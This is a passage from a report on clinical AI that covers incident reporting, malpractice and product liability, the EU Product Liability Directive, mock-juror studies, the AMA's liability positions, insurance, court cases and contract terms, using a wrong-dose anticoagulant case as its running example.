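Joint Commission and CHAI list several ways for hospitals to report problems externally. A hospital can send details without patients' names to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports and looks for patterns. It can also use the Joint Commission's process for sentinel events, which are serious and unexpected harms. CHAI was also planning a registry for health AI. Reporting through these routes is voluntary. They argue that keeping it voluntary and confidential lets hospitals learn from one another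 without a regulatory burden that could hold back useful tools.

If the tool is a medical device, FDA rules also apply. US hospitals must notify the FDA and the manufacturer of any death the device may have caused, and the manufacturer of any serious injury it may have caused. Doctors' offices are exempt from these requirements. Manufacturers have their own reporting duties, which include reporting some malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again.

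Most scribes in the United States, and decision support that meets the four FDA criteria, fall outside this system. If a scribe leaves a drug allergy out of a note and a patient dies, these device rules don't require the hospital or the developer to report the death to the FDA. In England the same scribe would probably count as a device, and its manufacturer would have to report a serious incident to the MHRA.

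The gap matters most for rare faults. Suppose a scribe reverses "do" and "don't" in a dangerous way once in every 50,000 notes. A clinic that writes 10,000 notes a year will see this about once in five years and will probably blame bad luck. A hundred such clinics will together see it about 20 times a year, which is enough to reveal a pattern if they all report to the same place. The developer may receive some complaints, but it has little commercial reason to publish them.

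Voluntary reports also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many notes the software wrote. A hospital that looks hard for errors may appear more dangerous than one that does not. The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, according to 24x7, but hospitals with weak monitoring are probably the least likely to apply. Until reporting is compulsory, a hospital can use its contract to require the developer to tell every customer promptly about any serious fault that one of them reports.

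## Assigning responsibility when a patient is harmed

An 81-year-old man takes apixaban, an anticoagulant that lowers his risk of stroke by making his blood clot less easily. He has taken 5 mg twice a day for years, but he now weighs 58 kg. The drug's US label halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level (a sign of weak kidneys). He should now take 2.5 mg twice a day, but he keeps taking 5 mg, and three weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. An incident report may protect other patients, but to get compensation he usually has to show that someone is liable.

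### Malpractice, hospital liability and product liability

A patient who is harmed could sue his doctor for malpractice. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists what a claimant has to prove: a duty, a breach of it (usually negligence), an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done.

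This standard is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, approved a restatement that relies less on what doctors customarily do and more on whether their care was reasonable, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). A doctor who signs AI drafts without reading them may therefore not be helped much by showing that colleagues do the same. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, warns in the article that courts could fault doctors for ignoring a useful tool or for relying on it too heavily.

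The patient could also sue the hospital as the doctor's employer. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, which can block this route, but the hospital also has its own duties. According to Medical Economics, these include validating tools, training staff and auditing results. A hospital that bought dosing software without checking that it received patients' current weights could be liable even if every doctor behaved reasonably. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws go further, making hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

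Suing the developer is harder in the United States. In a product liability claim, the patient typically argues that the software was defectively designed or had inadequate warnings, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. NSO also lists as a difficulty for claimants the question of whether a developer owes patients any duty when there is a human in the loop. A developer may therefore have a legal reason to keep a clinician's approval step, whether or not it catches errors.

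Federal authorisation can block claims too. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval bars many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which give manufacturers less protection. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether authorisation through one of these routes, called De Novo, could also block broad injury claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but *Medical Economics* expects it to matter for AI devices that use the same route.

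### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer is liable if its software is less safe than people are entitled to expect and this causes an injury, even if the developer was not careless.

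The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but the directive helps him in several ways:

- Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
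- If a defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a patient injured in 2027 could rely on a breach of device law but probably not on a failure to design the software for human oversight.

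The directive also limits the protection a doctor's signature gives the developer. If a defect and a doctor's carelessness together cause an injury, the developer is still fully liable to the patient, though it can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. A contract cannot remove the patient's rights, and the developer remains responsible for defects introduced by its updates.

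The directive does not cover a hospital that only uses the software, so claims against the hospital still depend on national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove. But a hospital that builds its own renewal app, or substantially modifies someone else's, can count as the manufacturer under the directive.

### One wrong dose in three cases

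The man's wrong dose could have come from a scribe, from decision support or from an app. In the scribe case, his doctor tells him to lower his dose to 2.5 mg, but the draft note lists the old dose and the doctor signs it. A colleague later prescribes from the note. In the decision-support case, the software recommends 5 mg because it uses his weight from two years ago, 66 kg, and the doctor accepts the recommendation. In the app case, the software renews his 5 mg prescription without asking his weight, and no clinician sees the request.

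| | Signed AI note | Accepted recommendation | Renewal by an app alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm | The doctor who signed, the colleague, the pharmacist, the developer, and the clinic if it allowed no time to check | The doctor, the hospital that supplied the old weight, and the developer that did not flag its age | The developer, the deployer, the physician who approved the renewal rules, and perhaps the pharmacist |
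| What the patient must prove against clinicians | A careful doctor would have noticed the wrong dose before signing | A careful doctor would have checked his weight | A careful physician would not have approved rules that ignored weight |
| What he must prove against the developer | The software was defective, and the signature did not break the link to his injury | The software was defective or lacked a warning that doctors needed | The software was defective, or the company was negligent |
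| Records that matter most | The recording, the original draft and the signed note | The screen the doctor saw, and the date of each input | His answers, the data retrieved, and the rules in force that day |

The patient has a strong claim against the doctor who signed the note, because the note contradicts the doctor's decision. To share the blame with the developer, the doctor needs to show that the software made the mistake. The original draft would prove that the doctor did not introduce the wrong dose while editing. Only the recording could show whether the doctor actually said "2.5", and a clinic that deletes recordings soon after signing would probably no longer have it. This is a drawback of the privacy compromise suggested earlier, but keeping the draft for longer than the audio would preserve part of the evidence.

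When a doctor accepts a wrong dose recommendation, responsibility depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed "66 kg, recorded two years ago", the doctor had a warning and could see that the patient was thin. If it showed only "5 mg recommended", more of the responsibility probably falls on the developer. If staff had already complained that weights were out of date and the hospital did nothing, the hospital is the most obvious defendant. The same mistake can therefore lead to a claim against the doctor, the developer or the hospital, and without a record of what the screen showed, a court may never learn which of them should be the defendant.

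When an app acts alone, there is no treating doctor to sue. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* makes this point about a pending suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, which focuses on whether the company designed a defective or poorly safeguarded product. The man could also sue the physician whose name is on the renewal, arguing that it was negligent to approve rules that lacked a weight check. The court would then have to decide what counts as reasonable for an app. A careful doctor with time to weigh him would have caught the problem, but a busy clinic approving a list of requests might not have.

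Old logs may matter in any of these cases, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping them is six months. Under the EU directive, a claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible.

### Proving that the error caused the bleed

Even a patient who proves a mistake can lose, because apixaban causes some bleeding at the correct dose. Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether the error more likely than not caused the injury. Let r₀ be the risk of a serious bleed on the right dose and r₁ the risk on the wrong one. If the wrong dose only adds bleeds, the share of bleeds on the wrong dose that it caused is:

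(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = 1 − r₀/r₁

The wrong dose accounts for more than half of the bleeds among patients who receive it only if it more than doubles their risk of bleeding. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 in 100 similar patients bleed on the correct dose of 2.5 mg and 5 in 100 bleed on the wrong dose of 5 mg. The wrong dose then caused 2 of every 5 bleeds, or 40 percent, and a court relying on these figures alone would reject the claim. If 7 in 100 bled on 5 mg, the share would be 57 percent and the claim could succeed.

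Evidence about the individual patient can change the result. A blood test on admission that found an unusually high level of the anticoagulant would strengthen his case, and a stomach ulcer that was already bleeding before the mistake would weaken it. The EU's presumption about typical injuries would also help him, since bleeding is a typical effect of too much anticoagulant.

A hospital that faces no lawsuit cannot conclude that its tool is safe. According to NSO, few negligent injuries lead to claims at all.

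### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The experiment varied whether AI had recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the doctor had followed the advice. Participants judged a doctor who gave standard care more favourably if AI had recommended it. A doctor who gave standard care after rejecting AI advice to give unusual care gained no similar advantage. These results suggest that a doctor worried about a lawsuit has some reason to follow AI advice, particularly when it recommends standard care.

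In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, the defence did little better than when no AI was used, so the software could hurt the defence more than it helped. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect in the brain-bleed case. Measuring the software's false-alarm rate may therefore help a hospital's doctors in court as well as in the clinic.

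In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about half when the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result. Recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice may therefore help clinicians legally, even though the clinical benefit is unproven.

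Participants in these experiments read short descriptions by themselves, while real jurors hear competing experts, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The results are therefore better evidence of whether AI advice makes people judge a doctor more or less harshly than of how often doctors would lose malpractice cases.

### The moral crumple zone

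The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the human nearest to an automated system for failures they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and criticised how Uber supervised its safety drivers.

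A doctor who must approve 60 renewals in an hour is in a similar position. The clinic sets the pace, the developer chooses what appears on the screen, and the doctor's name goes on the prescription. Earlier experiments suggest that even attentive doctors, including those with special training, would miss many errors. O'Kane and colleagues describe the same problem in their warning about "liability sinks".

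One argument against shielding doctors from liability is that a doctor who cannot be sued has less reason to check the AI's output. Liability also gives doctors a reason to refuse an impossible workload, since managers understand the objection "I would be liable for this." A patient may also find it fair that the person who signed the prescription answers for it.

The reply assumes that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. In a 2020 JAMA review of 37 studies, Mello and colleagues found that greater malpractice risk was mostly not associated with better care. However, these studies compared higher with lower liability, so they provide little evidence about the effect of removing it altogether, and none of them concerned AI review.

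Doctors lack the time to act on this incentive by themselves. If, using the previous section's figures, 0.5 percent of outputs contain a harmful error and a two-minute check catches 60 percent of these errors, then checking 1,000 cases takes about 33 hours and catches three errors, or one for every 11 hours of work. A doctor cannot add 11 hours to the week just because a court might later expect the checks. The clinic can make time for them by hiring staff or reducing the number of cases, but it has little financial reason to do so if the doctor bears the cost of the errors.

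The argument supports sharing liability more than removing the doctor's share. A doctor who had five minutes, a current weight on the screen and no reason to hurry should answer for ignoring the weight. If the clinic allowed the doctor ten seconds, the clinic should answer for most of the harm. Surgeons seem open to sharing liability. Medical Economics described focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU. Most accepted that the final responsibility was theirs, and some wanted to share it when they had followed AI instructions properly.

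### The AMA's liability brief and November policy

On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association released an issue brief that would divide liability for clinical AI among developers, health systems and physicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the brief as assigning responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". It summarises the brief as holding developers responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026) reports the association's argument that nobody should expect physicians to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology is outside their control.

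The test works well in the wrong-dose case. The doctor who signed the note could easily have corrected it. The doctor who accepted the recommendation could have weighed the patient, but may not have known that the software was using an old weight. No clinician could have stopped the app's renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so responsibility would fall mainly on the developer, the deployer and whoever approved the rules. But the test provides no way to divide the damages, so a court that finds three parties responsible still has to decide how much each one owes.

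On November 9 the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy on legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, and NewsBreak describe its main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient despite their having used it as intended.
- Vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable for defective products.
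- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- The law should protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The protection for declining advice addresses the danger that the juror experiments revealed. Without it, a claimant could use any rejected alert as evidence, and a doctor may follow doubtful advice to avoid liability. But absolute protection would also cover carelessness. At Penda, clinicians often failed to follow sound red alerts fully. Under a narrower rule, rejecting AI advice would not in itself be negligent, but a court could still consider whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

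Protecting doctors from liability when they use a tool "as intended" may shield them less than it appears to. If an AI scribe's instructions require users to verify every word, a doctor who signs a note after reading it quickly has not followed them, and developers would have a reason to write such instructions. Legislators could prevent this by requiring instructions that doctors can realistically follow in normal practice.

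The policy also seems to depart from the October brief. Suppose a defect made the software recommend 5 mg, and the doctor could easily have seen how thin the patient was. The doctor would bear some responsibility under the brief's test, but the November policy, as NewsBreak summarises it, would place liability on the vendor "rather than the physician". The brief gives the better answer, because the doctor was an extra safeguard and the patient had reason to expect it to work.

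The AMA has disagreed with the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, about who should be liable when AI contributes to patient harm. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, as objecting that the federation's principles would make physicians solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. In the AMA's 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions they wanted.

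### Objections from developers and insurers

Developers can reasonably object to paying for mistakes they did not control. A hospital may send the software outdated patient weights, switch off a warning or use it on kinds of patients it was never tested on. A developer also pays for the harm its product causes but earns nothing extra for the harm it prevents. If dosing software prevents ten serious bleeds for every one it causes, liability for that one could still drive it off the market, which would leave patients worse off.

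This argument supports limiting a developer's liability to its own defects, as product liability law already does in principle, but it is a weak reason to excuse those defects. Doctors also pay for their mistakes without receiving a bonus for each stroke they prevent, and developers can include the expected cost of claims in the price. Bettelheim writes that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor performance, because buyers struggle to find flaws in "black box" systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Its members would face the same costs if courts, rather than regulators, began to expect such monitoring.

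Insurers have a different difficulty because they set premiums from past claims, and clinical AI has produced few. Software errors can also harm many people at once, a risk NSO also mentions. A doctor with a bad habit may harm a few patients a year, whereas a faulty dosing rule in an app used by 500 clinics could reach all of them on the same day. An insurer that covers doctors in 50 cities can expect their mistakes to be largely independent, unless they all use the same product.

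Some malpractice insurers have set special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses and excluding experimental features, according to Medical Economics. Most AI scribes in the United States never go through FDA review, so a clinic with such a policy should ask whether its scribe is covered. The Doctors Company said in October 2025 that it had no exclusion for AI. In Europe, some insurers have set lower limits or higher deductibles for unvalidated tools. These terms could help by giving clinics a financial reason to test the tools they buy.

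### Court decisions and settlements so far

Courts have decided very little about clinical AI. In October 2025 Srivastava told Medical Economics that there was no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Existing decisions and settlements mostly concern older software, privacy, advertising or chatbots.

The most relevant decision came from the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, in a wrongful death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim explains that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, licence terms like these could protect developers from many claims over decision support, even when doctors have no practical way to check the advice. The reasoning would be harder to apply to an app that acts alone, because no doctor makes the final decision.

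In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot after a 14-year-old's suicide. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

Texas reached the first notable settlement over generated clinical text in September 2024. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised hospital patients' conditions for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below one in 100,000,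 so a hospital offered a similar figure should ask how many summaries were checked.

AI scribes have also led to lawsuits over consent. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* describes proposed class actions alleging that providers illegally recorded visits. One suit, filed in San Diego in November 2025 against the hospital group Sharp HealthCare, also alleges that notes falsely stated that patients had consented. If this is true, the software or its template produced a false statement about its own use, and clinicians signed it.

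Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Courts may generally be moving in that direction, but the Alabama decision shows that a developer of clinical software can still escape liability when a doctor makes the final choice.

### What contracts do with the risk

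A contract usually cannot stop an injured patient from suing, but it can determine who finally pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. A vendor might indemnify a hospital for defects in its software, or the contract might make the hospital indemnify the vendor for any claim arising from the software's use. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses in its October brief.

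A cap on liability can make a vendor's generous indemnity nearly worthless. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient $2 million, entirely because of a defect in software that costs $60,000 a year. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the hospital pays the other $1.94 million. If the contract also makes the hospital indemnify the vendor, and the patient sues the vendor instead, the hospital may have to pay the whole sum for a fault it could not have found.

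A buyer should therefore look for the following terms:

- The vendor covers losses from defects in its software, up to a limit that reflects a serious injury and not the subscription price.
- The vendor proves each year that it has enough insurance to pay.
- The hospital covers losses from its own data, settings and staffing.
- Neither party makes individual clinicians cover its losses.
- Both parties preserve logs and software versions as soon as either learns of a possible injury.

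A practice with three doctors has little power to negotiate, but it can compare vendors' standard terms, refuse to indemnify a vendor for defects in the vendor's own product, and ask its malpractice insurer to read the contract before the practice signs. If a vendor claims near-perfect accuracy but accepts almost no liability for errors, the practice has reason to doubt that the vendor trusts its own claim.

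### An allocation of duties

The table applies the AMA's test of authority, information and ability to prevent harm to all the tools in this report. It is a proposal for contracts and job descriptions, and a court may divide liability differently. Each duty should be assigned to a named person rather than to "the clinic", so that someone can be reached at night. When software acts alone, no clinician reviews the output before it takes effect, so the medical director's duties become more important. For this reason, the Cicero Institute's proposal to spare the director automatic liability for the software's outputs should not cover unsafe rules that the director approved.

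| | Before launch | In daily use | After a patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | States the intended use, known limits and error rates; tests the tool on relevant patients; carries insurance | Fixes faults; warns every customer about serious ones; announces updates in advance | Preserves the software version and logs; explains what the software did; pays for harm from its defects |
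| **Deployer** | Tests the tool on its own patients; gives reviewers enough time, training and authority; negotiates the contract | Supplies current data; monitors the tool and its reviewers; suspends the tool when necessary | Tells the patient; secures the records; pays for its staff's negligence and for its own failures in choosing, configuring or monitoring the tool |
| **Reviewing clinician** | Learns what the tool does badly; reports a workload that makes checking impossible | Checks the facts that could make an output dangerous; records reasons for important decisions to accept or reject advice | Reports what happened without altering the original record; answers for checks that time and information allowed |
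| **Medical director** | Approves the clinical rules, excluded patients and triggers for escalation; sets the limits for suspension | Reviews samples, complaints and near misses; narrows or stops the tool's use | Leads the clinical investigation; decides whether use may resume; answers for unsafe rules that they approved |
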